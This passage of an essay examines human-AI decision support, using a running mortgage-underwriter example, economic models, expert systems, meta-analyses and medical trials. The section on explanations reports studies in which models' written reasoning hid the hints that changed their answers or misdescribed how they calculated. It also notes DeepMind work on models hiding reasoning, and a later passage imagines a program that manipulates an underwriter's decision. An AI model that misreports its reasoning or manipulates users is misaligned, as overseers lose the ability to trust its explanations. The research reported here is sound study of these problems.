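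He also argues that copying people creates less wealth. Suppose Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines that did every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had free pots, tunics and bloodletting, but their living standards would have been far below ours. The example works only if the machines could do the jobs of the day but couldn't invent new ones, an ability that AI researchers are now also trying to match.

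His reassurance that whole jobs are very hard to automate is also dated. He cited his own work from 2018, which found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task, but that was before language models could write software or interview patients.

The argument is almost entirely about what a machine can do rather than how it reasons. A formula fitted to repayment data threatens a mortgage underwriter's job as much as a program built from his own rules, and more if it predicts better. Brynjolfsson himself observes that it is often easier for machines to exceed human performance than to match it. Avoiding human-like reasoning would therefore not protect the underwriter's job. Copying his reasoning matters mainly because it is one way to capture what he knows.

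### Whose work a machine extends

Three economists replied that a machine built to replace one person's skill can create opportunities for many others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, made the point with a model of a job that has two tasks. Finished output is limited by whichever task gets less done:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Only skilled workers do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Each worker has two hours. Without AI, a skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces one unit, and firms hire nobody else. If an AI takes over the first task, every worker can spend both hours on the second. For each skilled worker there was before, output after paying for the AI is

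2α(1 − β)(1 − c)

Here *α* is the total number of workers for each skilled one, *β* is the share of output lost by splitting the job between person and machine, and *c* is the cost of the AI per unit of output.

Suppose there are three workers for each skilled one, the split loses 30 per cent, and the AI costs 0.4. The three then produce 6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 2.52 units, where the skilled worker alone produced 1. If the workers get it all, each earns 0.84. The two unskilled workers gain if they could earn only 0.6 elsewhere. The skilled worker may lose, because he could have earned up to 1 while his skill was scarce.

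If everyone were skilled, *α* would be 1 and the AI would reduce output per worker from 1 to 0.84. Wages would fall if firms adopted it, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that this would be a Turing Trap. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many people lack the skill that the AI copies.

Their clearest example is the London taxi driver, who typically studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Phones now give anyone the best route. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but drivers who don't know the streets can now do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. That figure doesn't show how many hours they drove or how well they lived on their earnings.

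Technology that gives people new abilities instead of copying old ones can increase inequality. Agrawal and colleagues argue that personal computers and the internet did this because educated workers could make the most use of them. They leave open whether the companies that own AI will keep most of the gains. Their model also applies only when people still do a second task. If a machine can both navigate and drive, automating navigation no longer helps anyone get work as a driver.

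In medicine, they suggest that diagnostic programs could hurt doctors but let nurses and paramedics do more. This is close to Mazoué's human-assisted computer diagnosis. An economist can call it augmentation, since the nurse gains work and perhaps pay. But if she can't tell whether the diagnosis is right, no person has judged it, and the program has replaced the doctor in making that decision. Helping a worker's career is different from supporting a person's decision, and the economic debate is mostly about careers.

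### Testing people and machines together

If researchers improve what they measure, measuring something else could change what they build. In most tests, an AI model answers questions without a person's help. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed that researchers use more *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The name refers to the half-human creature of myth, not to the language model Centaur.

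Each test specifies who the person is, what the person and the machine can see and do, and how to score the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page on centaur evaluations writes performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Testers compare the person alone, *f*(0, *L*), with the AI alone, *f*(K, 0), and with the pair.

Suppose an underwriter spends 20 minutes on each of 100 old loan files and correctly predicts what happened to 70 of them. A program alone gets 80 right, and the two together get 84. The program improves the underwriter's score by 14, but the lender also learns that his 33 hours of work produced four more correct predictions than the program made alone. So a test meant to encourage collaboration can also give an employer a reason to end it.

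The project also suggests keeping records of how people and machines work together, to spot failures and teach better methods. Such records would be useful, but they would also contain an experienced underwriter's corrections, the kind of knowledge Brynjolfsson feared companies would extract from workers. According to the project page, the team's own evaluations are still in preparation.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) give another reason for joint tests in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They think current tests mostly reward confident answers and neglect what makes a good colleague, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting doubt. The main objection to joint tests is that recruiting people takes far longer than running a model on a list of questions. They propose quick tests of the model alone for basic screening, tests with simulated users while designers are improving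 it, and tests with real people before release. They concede that simulated users probably underrepresent tiredness and bias, which a good adviser has to cope with.

Some evidence suggests that doing a job and helping someone else do it take different abilities. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had language models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. Only one model's advice was better, on average, than no advice. The worker was a language model and a panel of language models judged the results, so the benchmark did not test how advice affects people. A human worker might make better use of good advice or find it easier to ignore bad advice.

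### What an adviser needs to know about the person

In 1985, Woods explained why an expert machine can be a poor adviser. He described an imaginary computer consultant that requests data, then offers the user a solution to accept or reject. Its designers have concentrated on the machine's expertise, which leaves the user to type in the data and catch its mistakes. He cited one proposal to make physicians more willing to accept a program's advice by letting them enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use those facts.

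This consultant is nominally a support system. Its user is responsible for the result and may overrule the machine, but if the consequences for him of wrongly overruling it would be too serious, he will accept whatever it recommends. He also gets little help in telling good solutions from bad ones. Woods quoted an account of circuit designers whose program laid out everything except five wires. The engineer who had to finish the job didn't know why the program had put things where it did, so he had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

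Studies of human advisers showed a better way. Alty and Coombs had observed people at universities asking specialists for help with computers. In unsatisfactory meetings, the specialist asked for facts, thought for a while, and gave a solution with little explanation. The solution often addressed a problem close to the user's, but not the user's actual problem. In successful meetings, the specialist and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

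Woods therefore wanted designers to start by finding out where people's thinking goes wrong. For example, an operator may fix on one explanation of a fault and stop considering others. A machine that gives its own diagnosis could make this worse, while one that displays neglected possibilities could help. To build the second kind, a designer needs a descriptive model of the operator's reasoning, but the machine doesn't have to reason the same way.

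This removes much of the apparent conflict with Brynjolfsson. "Modelling human reasoning" can mean building machines that match a worker's abilities, which worried him, or designing machines around the worker's difficulties, which Woods wanted.

Whitley (1990), in *Expert systems*, also thought that designers cared too much about the answer. He argued that people with a problem often care more about how they reach the answer, and that a program that supports this process lets them allow for facts missing from its knowledge base or look for alternatives to an answer they don't want. If the mortgage program shows the underwriter that the electrician's short trading history is what counts against her, he can see where her two-year hospital contract matters, which a risk score alone wouldn't show him.

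Research on memory suggested another kind of aid. Psychologists had found that doctors, car mechanics and people deciding under time pressure often reason from cases they remember. But people forget cases that a computer can easily store. *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding* (Kolodner, 1991) proposed that the computer find similar past cases and leave the decision to the person. The underwriter might see three other self-employed electricians and what happened to their loans.

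Here a theory of human reasoning led directly to a form of support, but the program still has a lot of influence because it chooses the cases. Three electricians who defaulted would leave a different impression from three who repaid. Even three fairly chosen cases are little evidence of how often such borrowers default, so a case-based aid could encourage people to forget the prior probability, as physicians often do.

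The same research on human reasoning can be used to replace people or to support them. Le Saux, Lenca and colleagues (1999), in *An Anthropocentric Tool for Decision Making Support*, described firms that had once seen human operators as the main source of error in process control but had come to value their knowledge. Their tool was meant to capture expert operators' strategies, partly because such experts are rare. A firm can then use those strategies to help its other operators or to employ fewer operators.

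### Machines that model their users

The most ambitious version of this idea is a machine that models each user as it works. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call such machines "thought partners". They want a partner to understand the user's goals, beliefs and limits, to behave in ways the user can understand, and to share an accurate picture of the world with the user.

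They propose to build the model of the user with Bayes' rule, the same rule that Pathfinder applied to diseases:

P(belief | what the user does) ∝ P(what the user does | belief) × P(belief)

One example is WatChat, a program that explains surprising results to programmers. Suppose a beginner adds "2" and "3" and is surprised to get 23 instead of 5. The beginner probably believes that the computer treats anything that looks like a number as a number. WatChat works out which mistaken belief would make the result surprising, then writes an explanation to correct it. An expert on the programming language who ignored that belief might give a true answer that didn't help.

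WatChat needs a good model of how programmers get confused, but it doesn't need to reproduce that confusion in its own reasoning. Collins and colleagues make a similar distinction between *human-centric* machines, which suit the people who use them, and *human-like* ones. They warn, citing Weizenbaum, that people may attribute intentions to a machine that merely seems human.

They offer a proposal with demonstrations, and say that no medical system yet meets all their requirements. They argue that designers should build explicit models of the user and the world, because systems trained on huge amounts of text did not reliably reason about other minds. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this argument needs new evidence, though the need to understand the user doesn't depend on it.

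Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a model of the user could also help a machine mislead, watch or manipulate people. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) showed in simulations that an AI with a model of a person could infer the person's limits and nudge them towards better decisions. The people were simulated, so the result doesn't show how well this would work with a real underwriter.

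But suppose it did, and the program learned that he approves almost any application if it shows him the savings first and the missed payment last. He would still read the file and click a button, but the program would largely determine which one. This may be acceptable if he knows about it and the program is set up to serve his aims. But if the lender has set it to increase lending, its accurate model of his reasoning lets it take over part of his decision.

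### Explanations and what produced the answer

A machine doesn't need to sound human to meet the requirement that users understand it. MYCIN met this requirement more directly, by listing the rules that had produced its conclusion. Woods had heard developers of commercial programs worry that competitors could learn enough from a series of such lists to build something comparable, which suggests that the lists revealed how the programs worked.

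An accurate list of rules can still be a poor explanation. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules often didn't include the reasons behind them. One rule kept the program from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for young children, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can stain growing teeth.

A language model can easily supply that reason. It can also write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, much as a person might. But this text may not report what led to the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of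 the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse.

Another Anthropic team looked inside an older Claude model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation followed the human school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not how it had done the calculation.

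Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needed to write it down to get there. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are part of the computation. In their experiments, models were much worse at hiding what they were doing on such problems. A recommendation on the electrician's mortgage might need only a few figures, so a model could probably reach it without writing anything down. A persuasive paragraph about her short trading history might then have had little effect on the recommendation, and could make a bad one harder to spot.

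People's explanations have a similar weakness, as with the pathologists who mostly named features that confirmed their diagnoses. But the underwriter can remove the missed payment from the electrician's file, run the program again, and see whether the recommendation changes, which he can't easily do with a colleague. With a language model he may have to repeat the test several times, because its answers can vary. If the recommendation stays the same, the missed payment was not decisive, even if the written reasoning emphasized it. Woods thought a good adviser should be able to answer "What would happen if x?", and a program can do that without reasoning like an underwriter.

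## When person and machine together decide better than either alone

An underwriter who reruns a program to test its advice takes time over it, and the lender pays for that time. If the program would have decided better by itself, the lender is paying for worse decisions. The case for keeping him is strongest if there is *complementarity*, which means that person and machine together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of loss, a measure of error:

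loss together < min(loss of the person, loss of the machine)

A person and a program working together have to beat whichever of them is better alone. If a program raises an underwriter's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has helped him, but if the program alone is right in 85 per cent of cases, the lender would still do better using it without him.

### What the person has to get right

Suppose a program and an underwriter each predict whether a borrower will repay. The program is right in 85 per cent of cases and the underwriter in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 applications, both are right on 68 and both are wrong on 3. Only the program is right on 17, and only the underwriter on 12.

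He and the program disagree on 29 applications, and his choice between the two answers matters only on those. The program is right on 17 of them, so to beat it he must pick the right side more than 17 times, or in more than about 59 per cent of the disagreements. If he always sides with the program, the pair scores 85 per cent, the same as the program alone. If he tosses a coin, the pair scores 82.5 per cent on average. If he picks the right side every time, the pair scores 97 per cent, the highest score possible.

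The numbers change with how good each of them is and how far their errors overlap:

| Program and underwriter | They disagree on | He must pick the right side in more than | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 80%, independent errors | 29% of cases | 59% of disagreements | 97% |
| 85% and 80%, both wrong in 10% of cases | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| 95% and 80%, independent errors | 23% | 83% | 99% |
| 85% and 70%, independent errors | 36% | 71% | 95.5% |

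The program and the underwriter might make the same errors because both rely on a credit report that leaves out a debt. A better program also makes the underwriter's task harder, because he is usually the one who is wrong when they disagree.

If he trusts the program more in every case, the pair can reach 85 per cent but no higher. To do better, he needs a reason to favour his own judgment in particular cases. The electrician's two-year hospital contract is one such reason, because the program was never given that information.

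### Expert systems built for both roles

In *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels*, Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000) directly compared expert systems that support decision makers with ones that replace them. They reviewed many years of commercial use and ran a pilot experiment with systems they developed for both roles in the same domain.

The advisory system did not save its users time, though many had expected it to. This is unsurprising, since someone who takes advice has to read it and still think about the case. The system that replaced the decision maker did make decisions more efficient. The advisory system could improve decisions, but only through what its users did with it. *Artificial intelligence for decision making in the era of Big Data* restates these findings and adds that the advisory system's users did not believe they had learned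 anything from it.

Edwards and colleagues also found that the two roles called for different knowledge bases. So a lender that switches a program from advising to deciding can't assume it will do both jobs well. A program that decides alone needs rules for things an advisory program can leave to the underwriter, such as the fact that a borrower's salary stops when he dies.

Replacing the human decision-maker was effective for operational decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and for tactical ones, such as how much each branch may lend this quarter. It had limits for strategic decisions, which are mostly unstructured, such as whether to start lending to the self-employed. *Enhancing knowledge-based systems with decision support tools* reports similar limits in a system for strategic marketing planning, which needs sophisticated analysis and expert judgement.

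The 2019 restatement quotes another reason from a researcher named Lee, who argued in 1985 that mechanical inference depends on words keeping a fixed meaning. A rule about "self-employed" borrowers might work for electricians and shopkeepers, then fail once the word also covers people who drive for Uber. Language models handle shifting meanings much better than rules do. But even with a better program, a firm rarely makes the same strategic decision often enough to learn whether its method works.

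One pilot experiment can't show how large these effects are in general, and the programs were simple by today's standards. But the finding about time has held up fairly well in later trials with doctors.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, each expressed as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

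| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the task was to decide | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when the task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

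The AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The first result may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI improves on the unaided person. They found no such signs for the second finding.

Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, while creative tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically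 significant.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, and on two of them the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. If the errors were independent, people were right in about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI over reviews, but needed 69 per cent to match the AI alone. Over birds, they were right in about 86 per cent and needed 61 per cent to match their own accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it.

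This weakens the case for using AI to support human decisions, because as machines improve, they will outperform people on more and more tasks. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

Results varied widely around the average, and the experiments mostly measured overall accuracy. An underwriter who slightly lowers a program's accuracy might still be worth keeping if he catches the occasional disastrous loan. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone.

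People and machines do make some decisions better together. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people chose how much stock to order, the job that Gorry and Scott Morton had considered fully structured. A formula recommended an amount, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives, the person with the formula or the language model with the formula. That figure is an average over only three versions of the task. One possible explanation is that an order is a quantity, so it allows a compromise, unlike a decision to approve or refuse a loan. If the machine suggests 120 units, the person would have chosen 80, and customers want 100, a compromise beats both.

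### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated what experts do wrong when they take a machine's advice. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of the medical conditions in the study have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every answer against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

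The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, but showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their probability estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

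Agarwal and colleagues explained this with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist follows ordinary Bayesian reasoning when *b* and *d* both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio allows for what she already knows. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, and the AI then gives a prediction that is ten times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. If that evidence is independent of hers, she should raise the chance to about 71 per cent. With the estimated weights, she raises it to only about 35 per cent.

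If the radiologists' only mistake had been to give the AI's predictions too little weight, the AI would have been less useful but never harmful. But they also treated its predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. MYCIN had the same flaw when two of its rules counted the same fever twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although they should have lowered them.

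*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory how this second error can rule out complementarity. A weak AI may do more harm than good because people count the shared evidence twice, while a strong AI may decide better alone. Complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The range of AI ability between those two points narrows as the person's and the AI's information overlaps more, and with enough overlap it disappears.

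The best statistical combination of the radiologists' judgements with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone, but the radiologists couldn't combine them that well in their heads. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

### Trials with doctors

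Language models give doctors advice in words, which might be easier to use than a probability. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, also not a significant difference.

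A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases in which they had to decide what to do for the patient. This time GPT-4 helped. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a gain of 6.5 percentage points, with physicians spending about two more minutes per case. As in the experiment by Edwards and colleagues, decisions improved but took no less time.

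The doctors in the diagnostic trial may not have known how to get good answers from GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore set up a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's, pointed out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. In a trial with 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent. The others averaged 75 per cent using ordinary resources, then 82 per cent after reading the AI's response. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the preprint gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. The better design brought doctors most of the way to the AI's score, but there is no sign that they beat it.

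Results have been better when the machine looks for something in an image. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, in which almost 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or with support from an AI. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44 per cent less reading work. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers. In a colonoscopy trial, a program that marked possible growths on the video raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40 to 55 per cent.

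These are the strongest results for support in medicine, and both come from real patients. But neither trial tested the machine alone, so they don't show that doctor and machine together do better than either alone. In colonoscopy the program can't work alone because it can't steer the instrument, so a hospital only needs to know whether the doctor does better with it.

### Accepting bad advice, rejecting good advice and losing skill

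*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may act on wrong advice or overlook something because the machine didn't point it out. Sánchez found evidence of both among people reading medical images, whose accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice from a model also misled physicians trained in AI literacy. This evidence comes from single or small studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

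If the mortgage program is right in 85 per cent of cases, an underwriter who carefully checks 100 recommendations will find nothing wrong with 85 of them. With hundreds of files waiting, he learns that checking usually finds no error, and he can easily get into the habit of accepting recommendations unchecked.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review in which practitioners used clinical decision support only about 34 per cent of the times they could have. Some of the advice they didn't use may have been useless, so this figure doesn't measure how often they were wrong to go without it. But if people trust the machine too much in some cases and too little in others, telling them to trust it more, or less, will reduce one error and worsen the other. The radiologists made both errors, giving the AI too little weight overall and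 still letting it push them in the wrong direction.

They lacked a good sense of when they themselves were likely to be right. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted whether AI would help them, but those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from it.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill a person needs to correct it. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy. When they worked without it afterwards, they found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they started using AI. The study only compared two periods, so something else may also have changed, such as the patients or the workload.

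If the effect is real, support can weaken the skill it depends on. In the mortgage example, an underwriter whose accuracy slips from 80 to 70 per cent has to pick the right side in 71 per cent of disagreements instead of 59. He is also less likely to notice when the program stops working. Sánchez cites a program that hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

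### Four ways to arrange the advice

**The person answers first.** If the underwriter has to record his own answer before he sees the program's, the program can't influence his first reading of the file. He also keeps practising, and every disagreement is visible. But he may then defend what he wrote.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who answered first did change their minds. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's response and fell in 12. But the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 per cent better on this part. That isn't a fair test of answering first, because the AI was usually right, and answering first should help most when the AI is wrong.

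In the trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but it received both together, and the transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis was biased towards the doctor's answer. A doctor who sees such agreement will feel more confident without having any new evidence. Designers can avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's opinion.

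**The machine criticises.** A 1988 list of roles for knowledge-based systems, by Bader, Edwards and others, included "critic" alongside roles such as assistant, tutor and automaton. A critic responds only after the person has decided, and only if it finds something wrong. In the mortgage example, the underwriter would re-examine 29 of every 100 applications and could spend more time on each. He would get no warning about the 3 that he and the machine both get wrong, and he would still have to decide the 29 correctly. Everett and colleagues combined criticism with a summary and open discussion, so their trial can't show how much the criticism contributed.

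**The machine gives evidence for and against.** The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that decision aids should show the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. The underwriter would see that the electrician's savings count in her favour and that her short trading history counts against her. With no recommendation to accept, he would find it harder to avoid thinking about the case, but he would also have more work to do and might weigh the evidence badly, as Dawes would expect.

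There is little direct evidence on this design. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a small step towards it by offering people two candidate answers from the AI instead of one. On questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. But people improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions, and seldom by catching its mistakes.

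**Person and machine divide the cases.** Each case goes to either the machine or a person, so nobody has to weigh the machine's advice. Countrywide's CLUES worked roughly this way, approving some loans on its own and sending the rest to underwriters. Suppose the mortgage program has high confidence scores for 700 of every 1,000 applications and gets 665 of those right, but gets only 185 of the other 300 right, which makes 85 per cent overall. If an underwriter takes the 300 and gets 210 right, the total rises to 87.5 per cent, even though he is right on only 70 per cent of his share.

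The method works only if the person does better than the machine on cases that are hard for the machine, and some of those cases are hard for people too. People did better in the radiology experiment, but in the study by Xu and colleagues, unaided people scored 28.4 per cent on the questions where the AI had low confidence, well below the AI itself.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows that dividing questions between AI and people could improve accuracy, but that it is hard to decide which should answer each one. The AI answered 65.3 per cent of 3,957 questions correctly, and groups of people working without AI correctly answered a further 12.7 per cent that it got wrong. A perfect method of assigning each question to the AI or the people would therefore score 78 per cent. None of the methods tested came close to that score reliably across tasks. Giving people AI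 assistance didn't solve the problem either, because they then corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which designers had assigned separate parts of a task to person and machine in advance. The average effect was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. When the machine alone decides better than the person alone, dividing the work still looks more promising than asking someone to approve every answer, because it uses the person only where they can improve the decision.

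It could also wear down his skill in a new way, because an underwriter who sees only the files that are difficult for the program may forget what an ordinary good application looks like. The lender could also send him some of the easy files, chosen at random and without the program's answer. He would stay in practice, and his decisions would give the lender a regular check on whether the program should still handle those files alone.

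## Can a machine imitate moral judgement, and should it?

The lender can compare its underwriter with its program because borrowers either repay or don't, but moral decisions have no similar result to check. Suppose the electrician gets her mortgage, then breaks her wrist two years later, can't work and misses five payments. The law allows the lender to take her house. A formula can estimate what the lender would lose by waiting, but a manager still has to decide whether it would be wrong to evict her. To have a program decide this, the lender would need to know what the program should copy, which depends partly on what a moral judgement is.

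### Three views of what makes a moral answer right

Philosophers called *moral realists* think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or feels. On this view, whether it is wrong to evict the electrician is a matter of fact, like whether her wrist is broken. The manager's opinion, like a doctor's diagnosis, is evidence about the fact and can be mistaken. A formula fitted to his past decisions might do better than he does, as Goldberg's formulas did, but it would keep any error he shares with everyone else. For centuries many respectable people saw nothing wrong with owning slaves, and a program trained on their verdicts would have labelled slavery acceptable.

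Goldberg had the patients' diagnoses, so he could check that his formulas beat the psychologists. Moor's problem of unclear standards is hardest for moral judgement, because nobody has a list of true moral answers to test a program against. If a program's answer about the electrician differed from almost everyone's, a realist would have to examine its reasons to find out whether it had detected something people had missed or made an error.

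*Constructivists* think that a moral answer is right because a proper process of deliberation would lead to it. John Rawls, the best-known constructivist, imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. In the electrician's case, they might choose a rule on evictions without knowing whether they would be borrowers, lenders or the savers whose money the lenders use.

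The process matters more here than it does to a realist, because it is what makes the answer right. But the process is idealised, and a manager rushing through forty files doesn't follow it, so a program that copied his steps would copy the wrong ones. A machine might come closer to the ideal, since it has no house or savings of its own at stake. Other philosophers, such as Jürgen Habermas, think the people affected must actually take part in the discussion. If so, simulating the discussion isn't enough, just as predicting a jury's vote doesn't produce a verdict.

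*Expressivists* think that someone who calls the eviction wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A machine without attitudes could still produce the sentence "it would be wrong to evict her", but it would only be reporting what other people disapprove of. If disapproval is just a state that steers what someone does, a machine might have it, but if it also has to be felt, a machine without feelings couldn't. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the point where thought becomes practical, and argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good will have to make its own.

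On all three views, the lender has little reason to copy how the manager actually reasons. The lender has a better reason to copy his verdicts, because they can be evidence of the right answer or of what people think.

### Whether anyone can write the rules down

A computer might be unable even to copy moral verdicts if it needs rules and nobody can write morality down as rules. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody can. He wrote that, however subtle the moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong", in a passage that John Danaher quotes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015).

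Suppose the lender makes it a rule to give six months' grace to any borrower who can't work because of an injury. The rule helps the electrician, but it also helps a man with $300,000 in the bank, so the lender adds an exception for people with large savings. Then a manager learns that the man is keeping the money for his disabled daughter's care. The lender can add an exception to the exception, but McDowell would expect the new rule to fail in another case too.

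Jonathan Dancy thinks rules fail because a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it, according to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*. For example, people laughing at a joke usually counts in its favour, but if the joke humiliates someone in the room, the laughter makes it worse. Dancy's view is known as *moral particularism*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he says its strongest defensible version allows that there may be some moral principles, which he compares to crutches, but holds that good moral thinking doesn't depend on them.

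This conflicts with the formulas that Dawes admired, which fixed in advance whether each fact counted for or against. But a formula can also handle a fact that changes sides:

value of telling the joke = laughter − 2 × laughter × humiliation

Laughter counts in favour of the joke if humiliation is 0 and against it if humiliation is 1. So examples of reasons that count for an act in one case and against it in another aren't enough to rule out every formula. A particularist also has to show that no finite list of such terms would cover morality, which is much harder.

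Other philosophers think some reasons always count in favour of an action, or always against it. W. D. Ross listed duties, such as gratitude, that always count, although another duty may matter more in a given case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes his position as a more moderate particularism. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons*, objected to Dancy that making an animal suffer always seems to count against an action. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book, grants that people can think morally without principles, but argues that what matters is whether they can do it well.

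If Ross and Crisp are right, a programmer could at least list some of the morally relevant facts and say whether each counts for or against an action. Deciding which duty matters more when two conflict would still take judgement.

### Learning from cases

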